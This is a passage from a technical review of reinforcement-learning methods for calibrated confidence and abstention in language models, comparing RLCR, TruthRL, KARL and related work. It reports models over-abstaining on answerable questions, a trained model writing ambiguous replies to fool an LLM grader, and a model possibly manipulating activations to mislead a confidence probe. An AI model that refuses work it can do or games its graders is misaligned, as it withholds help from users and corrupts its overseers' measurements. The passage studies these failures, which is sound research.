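Other experiments found similar effects. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a correctness-only reward and tested it on AIME 2024, which has 30 hard competition problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same model in a similar way, and its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.32 on mathematics but rose from 0.34 to 0.48 on other tasks.

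### How much the confidence says about individual answers

On HotpotQA, a model that always stated its average accuracy of about 62% as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-only model and 0.21 for RLCR. Lowering all confidences to that constant could therefore account for about five-sixths of RLCR's improvement, and only the rest required giving higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be correct.

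Results vary across other models and tasks. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.28 on HotpotQA, no better than the 0.24 from a constant confidence. But both models beat a constant confidence on new tasks, where OLMo-2-7B scored 0.22 against 0.25 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.17 against 0.23. The Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics scored 0.28 on new tasks, worse than the 0.25 from a constant confidence.

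The written analysis of possible errors improved calibration less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. They also trained classifiers to predict correctness from each model's output. The analyses helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but one with 7 billion did about as well without them, so a large enough classifier can apparently find most of the same information in the solution itself.

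Stated confidence can also improve voting among repeated answers. In confidence-weighted voting, the answer with the highest total confidence wins. If three rollouts answer "Sydney" with 20% confidence each and two answer "Canberra" with 70% each, a majority vote picks Sydney, but the weighted vote picks Canberra by 1.4 to 0.6. Averaged over seven datasets, weighted voting beat both a plain majority vote and picking the single most confident answer. A later comparison by Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, did not show this benefit. Weighting votes by RLCR's confidence slightly lowered average accuracy in that comparison, from 68.3% to 67.5%.

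### Contradictory answers and a misleading loss of accuracy

If only one answer to a question can be right, the probabilities of the different answers can't add up to more than 1. A model breaks this rule if it states 70% for Canberra in one rollout and 60% for Sydney in another. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on new tasks, though by less than after correctness-only training. The reward scores each rollout separately, so it does not directly penalize contradictions between rollouts.

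Confidence can also vary when the answer stays the same. Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with RLCR and found that it often stated quite different confidences in rollouts with the same meaning. Damani and colleagues found mostly small differences, but they kept the whole solution fixed and resampled only the analysis and confidence, which leaves less room for variation.

Damani and colleagues also tried to improve the written analyses for mathematics, which were often generic. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This warm-up raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on new tasks was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up. In its outputs, the model often reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, which suggested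 that the lower accuracy was not simply due to forgetting. Adding a sentence to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The same sentence made the confidence scores look slightly worse. ECE on new tasks rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the earlier advantage may have come from low confidence in answers that were wrong only because of the formatting fault.

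### Drift towards a constant confidence

Yu and colleagues retrained RLCR on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without any supporting text. The table gives averages over four question-answering datasets.

| Model | ECE, untrained → RLCR | AUROC, untrained → RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 → 0.163 | 0.75 → 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.259 → 0.199 | 0.79 → 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.184 | 0.74 → 0.68 |

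They conclude that RLCR drifts towards a near-constant confidence. However, they compare two different measures of confidence. The untrained model's confidence comes from the semantic entropy of 16 sampled answers, while RLCR's is a number stated after a single answer. The lower AUROC shows that this number ranks questions less well than 16 samples from the untrained model do, but not that training made the stated confidence less informative. In the original experiment, which used stated confidence before and after training, AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.54 to 0.69.

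The retrained models also behaved differently from a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence. Such a model would have an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of zero, whereas the retrained models had AUROCs well above 0.50 and ECEs between 0.18 and 0.24 on HotpotQA.

Reports disagree on how RLCR distributes its confidences. In the original HotpotQA experiment, the confidences covered the full range, with many between 40% and 80%. Wang and colleagues found a much narrower range than with their own method, and Ma and colleagues found that RLCR's confidences collapsed towards extreme values. Differences in models, training data and optimizer may explain some of the disagreement. The version of GRPO that Ma and colleagues describe divides by the standard deviation. If their RLCR runs did the same, the bias that Bereket and Leskovec identified would push confidences to the extremes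 on questions where all rollouts agree.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Three successors to RLCR start from the claim that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. Their results, averaged over several sets of math problems, are below.

| Experiment | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, successor | ECE, RLCR → successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 → 0.128 |
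| Wang and colleagues, Qwen-7B distilled from R1 | 62.1% | 61.0% | 61.8% | 0.189 → 0.091 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.22 → 0.18 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.29 → 0.25 |

RLCR lost accuracy in every row, by 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points in the original mathematics experiment. The comparison also depends on the prompt. When Ma and colleagues asked their correctness-only model to state a confidence, as RLCR does, its accuracy was 57.4% instead of 60.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR's. Against the model prompted this way, RLCR scored lower on AIME 2024 (32.8% against 40.0%, a gap of about two of the 30 problems) and AIME 2025, but higher on the three easier sets. The evidence for a real loss is stronger for Qwen3-14B, where RLCR scored lower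 on all five sets, and for programming, where its accuracy on one benchmark was 26.7% against 32.0%.

Some losses may also come from formatting faults like the one after the warm-up. Wang and colleagues' RLCR model got 17.3% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions where random guessing would get 25%.

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. In an overconfident model, correct answers tend to have somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones. Making correct answers more frequent therefore raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. They prove that in such a model the gradients for accuracy and calibration, the directions in which training would change the parameters for each goal, partly oppose each other.

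The proof holds fixed the accuracy that confidence should match, but training raises it. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong. Its average confidence is 89%, which is 49 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 50% and these confidences stay the same, the average becomes 90%, which is only 40 points too high, so the model is less overconfident.

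The RLCR formula suggests a different conflict. A correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one with the same confidence q, so the Brier term strengthens the incentive to be right when q is above 50% and weakens it when q is below. This could explain why the Qwen3-8B experiment's losses were on the AIME problems, where calibrated confidence is usually low. None of these experiments tests that explanation, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the effect among rollouts that state the same confidence.

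### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), the method Ma and colleagues propose, gives the two parts of each rollout separate advantages. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the correctness-only reward, and the confidence tokens receive

confidence reward = −|q − t|

The target t is the average of the share of correct rollouts in the group and the rollout's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). The group's share is a steadier signal than a single outcome. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258, which is good evidence that the separation helps.

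However, this reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of a group's rollouts are correct and the model can't tell which. The target is then 0.8 for the correct rollouts and 0.3 for the others. Stating 60% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.24, but stating 80% gives only 0.20. If 40% of the rollouts were correct, the best confidence to state would be 20%. The formula therefore doesn't explain the low measured ECE, because it rewards overstating high confidence and understating low confidence.

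Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation with less success. They took a model that had finished correctness-only training and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, whereas DCPO trains both the answer and the confidence from the start. The model kept its accuracy on HotpotQA, but its ECE was 0.08 and its AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that the finished model's outputs had too little variety for further training to work well.

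### A margin between good and bad reasoning steps

Wang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM), replaces the stated confidence with a probe that reads the model's internal activations. During training they cut each line of reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and repeat this to estimate the chance of success from that point. The probe learns to predict this chance. The model's reward is

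reward = ±1 for the final answer + 0.1 × (average probe confidence at good points − average at bad points)

A point is good if at least half of the answers forced from it are correct. The margin alone would be highest if confidence were 100% at every good point and 0% at every bad one, so it does not reward honest probabilities. Any calibration has to come from the probe, which is trained separately on a proper scoring rule. The model could in principle raise its reward by changing its activations so that the probe gives wrong estimates, although continually retraining the probe works against this.

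RLCM's ECE in the table comes from the probe and RLCR's from stated confidence, so they are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, using the same probe and a weight of 0.1 throughout. On AIME 2024, ECE was 0.224 with a Brier penalty on the final answer alone, 0.064 with a Brier penalty at intermediate points, and 0.061 with the margin. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring intermediate points. Accuracy was between 49.2% and 49.6% in all three cases, so the Brier penalty did not reduce it. On AIME 2025 the margin helped more, with an ECE of 0.123 against 0.171 for the Brier penalty at intermediate points.

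### A second stated confidence

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, keeps the RLCR reward and asks the model for another number, its confidence r that the reasoning is sound. It then subtracts a penalty:

penalty = 0.4 × (q − r)² if the answer is correct
penalty = 0.15 × r² if the answer is wrong

The penalty makes the best answer confidence slightly lower than p. For p = 0.6, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating about 57% for the answer and 46% for the reasoning. This reduction is probably not the main reason for the lower ECE. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the model could state r = 0 every time and lose nothing by reporting q = p, yet that version had the lowest ECE on new tasks, 0.15 against 0.20 for RLCR. Learning to state low confidence in its reasoning may have led the model to state lower confidence in its answers too.

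Lee and Lee shuffled the full method's confidences at random among the answers to check whether the method had merely spread them more widely. On new tasks, shuffling raised ECE only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below RLCR's 0.20, and raised the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.50. Since a shuffled confidence is unrelated to the particular answer it is attached to, about nine-tenths of the improvement in ECE over the correctness-only model did not depend on knowing which answers were right.

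## A fixed reward for saying "I don't know": TruthRL and abstention collapse

A model trained with RLCR always answers, and the user decides how much confidence is enough. Trainers can instead teach the model to make that decision by giving "I don't know" its own reward. The model then receives one of three rewards, depending on whether it answers correctly, abstains or answers incorrectly.

An answer with success probability p earns p × correct + (1 − p) × wrong on average, while an abstention always earns the same amount. Answering therefore pays when

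p > (abstain − wrong) / (correct − wrong)

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the break-even probability is 0.5. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 4 moves it to 0.8, and raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 instead moves it to 0.75. With the correctness-only reward, it is 0. A three-valued reward is less demanding than a proper scoring rule, because the model only has to know whether its probability of being correct is above or below the break-even probability.

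### TruthRL

In *TruthRL* (2026, first released in September 2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues used the values 1, 0 and −1 with standard GRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets, with and without retrieved documents. A larger Llama model graded the answers. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

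The table gives averages over the four datasets for the two settings in which accuracy changed most, one upwards and one downwards.

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | Untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama, with documents | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, with documents | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, no documents | Untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
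| Qwen, no documents | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, no documents | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Models trained with the binary reward almost never abstained. With the three-valued reward, the Llama model's rate of wrong answers was 28.9 percentage points lower than with the binary one, and its rate of correct answers was 7.8 points lower. If the two versions knew the same things, the extra abstentions were on questions the model would have answered correctly about 21% of the time, well below the break-even point. The version trained with the three-valued reward also abstained selectively. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary version was nearly always wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained only 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before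 training.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. On CRAG, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions with −0.5, 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with 0.5. They recommend 0 because it gave the best "truthfulness", defined as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average reward when a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so it favours the model trained with those rewards. If each abstention counted for half a point in the evaluation, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2.

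### Collapse on NaturalQuestions

The same reward worked much less well in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The model was trained to answer questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real web search queries, without documents or written reasoning. Accuracy fell early in training at all three batch sizes tested. At the smallest, 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question. All rewards were then equal, so learning stopped.

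Even the versions they kept for the final comparison abstained heavily. KARL, in the table, is their own method.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness-only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed three-valued | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
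| Qwen 2.5 7B | Untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correctness-only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed three-valued | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

To find the cause, Gao and colleagues sampled a group of eight answers per question from the untrained models. Most groups that mixed abstentions with other outcomes contained only abstentions and wrong answers. In such a group, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever it earns a higher reward than a wrong answer. Since these groups dominate early on, training makes the model more likely to abstain before it has had much chance to find correct answers.

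### How the size of the penalty cancels

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a further consequence. Suppose a share f of a group abstains, the rest is wrong, and the two rewards differ by d. The group mean lies f × d above the reward for a wrong answer, and the standard deviation is d × √(f(1 − f)). The advantages are therefore

abstaining: (1 − f) × d / (d × √(f(1 − f))) = √((1 − f)/f)
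wrong answer: −f × d / (d × √(f(1 − f))) = −√(f/(1 − f))

The difference d cancels in any group with only two reward values, so a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 100. This ignores a small constant that Gao and colleagues add to the standard deviation. They state only that the advantage of abstaining is positive, but the cancellation follows from their formula.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can erase the intended threshold. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4, so the break-even probability is 0.8. If the model has a 0.7 chance of being right, it should abstain. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's average advantage without the division is 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.3 × 3.5 = −0.44, so training correctly discourages answering. With the division, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, an average of +1.06, so training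 encourages answering.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove in general that when answers are so rare that a group has at most one, that answer's average advantage is proportional to 2p − 1, so the break-even probability is 0.5 for every penalty. The penalty still matters in groups with all three outcomes. The same division pushes forecasts of chance events to the extremes (see the section on Rewarding Doubt).

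With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the intended break-even probability is already 0.5, so the cancellation doesn't change it and can't by itself explain the collapse that Gao and colleagues saw.

### How abstention spreads to easy questions

When every attempt in a group is wrong, abstaining is usually the right choice for that question. But the same parameters control abstention on all questions, so reinforcing it there also makes the model abstain more on other questions, which causes the damage. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate parameter for each question would not collapse.

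They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything loses reward on average. Their optimizer did not divide by the standard deviation. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The reward signal from the hard questions caused the drop, since the median stayed at 1.000 in control runs that removed only that signal.

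A model in this state recovers slowly. If it attempts a question with probability x, the reward's effect on whether it attempts the question is proportional to x(1 − x), which is close to zero when x is close to zero. Trainers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the penalty's effect on this decision shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. A model with 7 billion parameters recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

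According to Che and colleagues, a model collapses only if answering every training question would lose reward. This fits the contrast between the two experiments. Before training, both of Gao and colleagues' models gave more wrong answers than right ones on NaturalQuestions, while Wei and colleagues' Llama model with documents gave more right ones on CRAG. But meeting this condition does not always cause collapse. Without documents, Wei and colleagues' Qwen model started at 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong on CRAG, and it still attempted a third of the questions after training.

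Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and give a confidence, then applying a threshold only when people use the model. Their method rewards correctness and calibration together, as RLCR does. On the same mixture, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Because the confidence came from a probe on the model's internal activations, the result may not apply to a confidence the model writes out.

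### KARL's changing reward

Gao and colleagues kept abstention as an action but made its reward depend on whether any rollout in the group is correct. If at least one is, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns −1. If none is, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

This lowers the break-even probability when most rollouts attempt an answer. An answer earns 2p − 1 on average. If k other rollouts in the group attempt the question, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so an abstention earns 2(1 − p)^k − 1 on average. The two are equal when p = (1 − p)^k, which gives p ≈ 0.20 when all seven other rollouts attempt the question. KARL is therefore more accurate partly because it encourages guesses that the fixed reward would discourage.

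As more rollouts abstain, the break-even probability rises. It is 0.5 when only one other rollout attempts the question, and when none does, an abstention always earns the maximum reward. The changing reward can therefore also push the model to abstain too much. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues use the correctness-only reward on half the questions in the first half of training. Under that reward, a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions produces no learning signal. Without this stage, the Llama model abstained on 50.0% of NaturalQuestions and got 36.0% right. When the first stage used the correctness-only reward on every question, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

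KARL scored higher than the fixed reward on correct minus wrong answers in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four datasets. The exception was Qwen on NaturalQuestions, where KARL scored 2.1 points and the fixed reward scored 6.8.

### Larger penalties

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty for wrong answers while keeping the reward at 1 for correct answers and 0 for abstentions, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used GRPO without the division, so the penalty kept its full weight. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty, the model answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly. With penalties from 1 to 10, it answered fewer than 2% wrongly and abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

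With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. This was a failure of training, because total abstention was not the best strategy. The model trained with a penalty of 10 earned 0.559 per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20, while total abstention earns 0.

On harder competition mathematics, a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, did not collapse. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.4% of the problems and its correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. That trade-off is reasonable if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their models with an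 RLCR-style model that abstained below the matching confidence threshold. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation did better when they did. A later section covers penalties that vary with a threshold stated to the model.

### Different rewards for abstaining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the reward for abstaining, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions.

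| Abstention reward | Break-even p | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The weaker model, Granite, went from 7% to 78% abstention after a small change in the reward. This is expected if collapse begins once answering everything no longer earns a higher reward than abstaining. Granite answered about 47% of the questions correctly before training, so answering everything earned about −0.06 on average, which is higher than an abstention reward of −0.25 but lower than one of 0. Qwen started at 67.5%, so answering everything earned 0.35, more than any abstention reward in the table. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

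On mathematics, Granite had the opposite problem. It almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning alone had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the abstention rate stayed at 0%. After supervised training on examples of abstention, the same model declined to answer 96% of the problems when the abstention reward was 0.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the incentive to abstain for each question. They estimate p, the model's chance of answering correctly, from the share of correct answers in a group of attempts. They then compute the usual GRPO advantages for rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention. Adding 1 − 2p to the reward instead would also raise the group mean and weaken the signal for rare correct answers to hard questions. In their test, that version lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

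Pan and colleagues criticize the fixed reward because its threshold stays at 0.5 however hard the question is, but their adjustment does not move the threshold. Like the abstention's original advantage, the adjustment is positive when p is below 0.5 and negative when p is above it, so it strengthens the existing incentive but never reverses it. The measured gains are small. In a single run with Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test datasets, which is close to chance.

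### Over-abstention and how to measure it

Over-abstention means declining questions that the model could answer well enough to justify the risk. It is a form of gaming, because "I don't know" earns a safe reward even when it is false. Unlike a deliberate mistake under a pure Brier reward, declining every question does not earn the maximum, because a model that abstains selectively earns more. The reward formula is therefore sound, and the problem is how training searches for the best behaviour.

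Many papers report accuracy on answered questions, but this measure hides abstention collapse. When Jha and colleagues raised Granite's abstention reward from −0.25 to 0, its accuracy on answered questions rose from 50% to 71%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 46% to 15%. They also report "abstention recall", the number of abstentions divided by the number of abstentions plus wrong answers, which is 100% for a model that declines every question.

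Combined scores can mislead too. Gao and colleagues use one called Rely:

Rely = (1 − abstained) × (1 − wrong) + abstained × correct

Rely correctly gives total abstention a score of 0. But once a model abstains on more than half the questions, turning a wrong answer into an abstention lowers its score. A model that answers 37% of questions correctly and abstains on the other 63% scores 0.60. If it abstains on only 50% and answers the other 13% wrongly, it scores 0.62. Qwen could correctly answer only about 37% of the questions in NaturalQuestions, so Rely penalizes caution there. On that dataset, Rely puts KARL far ahead of the fixed reward, at 51.3 against 26.0.

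Pan and colleagues use F1, the harmonic mean of abstention precision (the share of abstentions that were warranted) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines). A model that always abstains has perfect recall but poor precision, which lowers its F1. However, the labels record whether a question is answerable, regardless of whether the model knows the answer, so admitting ignorance of an obscure but answerable fact counts as a mistake.

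Reporting the shares of correct, wrong and declined questions together lets readers apply whatever penalty suits their use, but it doesn't show whether the model could have answered the questions it declined. Che and colleagues checked this directly by forcing answers. Mohamadi and colleagues did something similar by asking a model the same puzzle up to 64 times, until it stopped abstaining. For the model trained with a penalty of 1, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so about four-fifths of the abstentions became correct answers. The model reasons before it decides whether to answer, so an abstention may accurately reflect one failed attempt, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can solve the puzzle.

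Abstention rates also depend on what counts as abstaining. When Gao and colleagues used a language model to grade responses as correct, wrong or abstaining, the model they were training began to write ambiguous responses. The grader marked these as correct if they contained the right answer and as abstentions if they did not, so the trained model avoided the penalty for errors. Gao and colleagues now search for phrases such as "I don't know" first and grade only the remaining responses.

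## Penalties tied to a stated confidence threshold

A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one level of risk. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could be dangerous. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the penalty in the prompt, so that the same model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. The group first proposed this in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, as a way to score models in tests, but other researchers soon turned it into a training reward.

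### The scoring rule

The prompt states a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). An answer with success probability p therefore earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p exceeds t, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and abstain below it.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average reward if p = 0.6 | Average reward if p = 0.8 |
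|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

A threshold of 0 gives the correctness-only reward, and 0.5 gives TruthRL's three-valued reward. An equivalent version gives t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used that version in their experiments because "abstaining earns 75% credit" is easier to understand than a penalty of 3. (The preprint misprints the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2.)

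The preprint uses the term "behavioral calibration" for following the rule at every threshold. A behaviorally calibrated model doesn't have to state a probability. Testers can check its calibration by asking the same questions at several thresholds and counting correct and wrong answers.

### The case against accuracy benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models' false statements originate in pretraining, when the models learn to predict text. Facts that appear only once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, and developers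 choose models and methods partly by their benchmark scores.

They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors may get 5 or 6. Adding separate tests for hallucination would not change the incentive much if the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

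On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The company's newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per error it would score −0.56 points per question, against −0.05 for GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

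They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, this lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, for example from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised all four models' scores, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped slightly at a stated penalty of 0, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the gain shows only that a second attempt helps.

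### Objections and adoption

OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate* that better models won't eliminate the problem, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since a model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails. OpenAI also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always abstain. That is true, but a model can abstain on the right questions only if it can estimate its own chance of success.

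The harm of an error depends on the situation, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the threshold makes the grading fair even if the number is random, just as some school exams state their penalty for wrong answers. They concede that users rarely state a threshold, so good behaviour in such a test may not carry over to ordinary conversation. They also concede that three outcomes are too few to cover hedged answers such as "I would guess".

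Che and colleagues present their work on abstention collapse as a caveat to the proposal. A penalty that measures a finished model fairly can still make a model abstain on everything when used in training, so the objection is to training on the rule, not to using it in benchmarks.

Frontier developers have adopted parts of the idea. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that adds 1 for each correct answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding that rule to the prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but assigns no numbers. Neither the score nor the ranking shows that these companies train their models on such rewards.

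### Why training on random thresholds failed

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the most direct approach, which was to draw a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each training problem, state it in the prompt and set the rewards to match. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics. On AIME 2024, the trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It abstained often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues concluded that varying the threshold made the training signal too noisy.

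*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) gives a more specific explanation. The threshold affects the reward only through the size of the penalty. As the previous section explained, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of that size in groups with only two reward values. Groups with all three outcomes preserve some of the threshold's effect, but they were rare in training and became rarer as it continued.

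Removing the division can let a few questions with high thresholds dominate the updates, because the penalty has no upper limit. It is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, and its average over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is infinite.

### A stated confidence as a bundle of bets

Wu and colleagues' solution was to remove the threshold from the prompt and have the model state a confidence q with its answer. A fixed rule can then show the answer to users whose threshold is below q and replace it with "I don't know" for everyone else. The training reward is this rule's average score across all thresholds.

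To keep the penalty finite, multiply the payoffs at each threshold by 2(1 − t). A correct answer then earns 2(1 − t), a wrong one earns −2t and an abstention still earns 0. The break-even probability is still t, because all three payoffs change by the same factor. A model that states q answers at every threshold from 0 to q and abstains at the rest, so its total reward is

correct: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²
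wrong: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

These are exactly the rewards of RLCR, which Damani and colleagues had obtained by subtracting the Brier score from the correctness-only reward.

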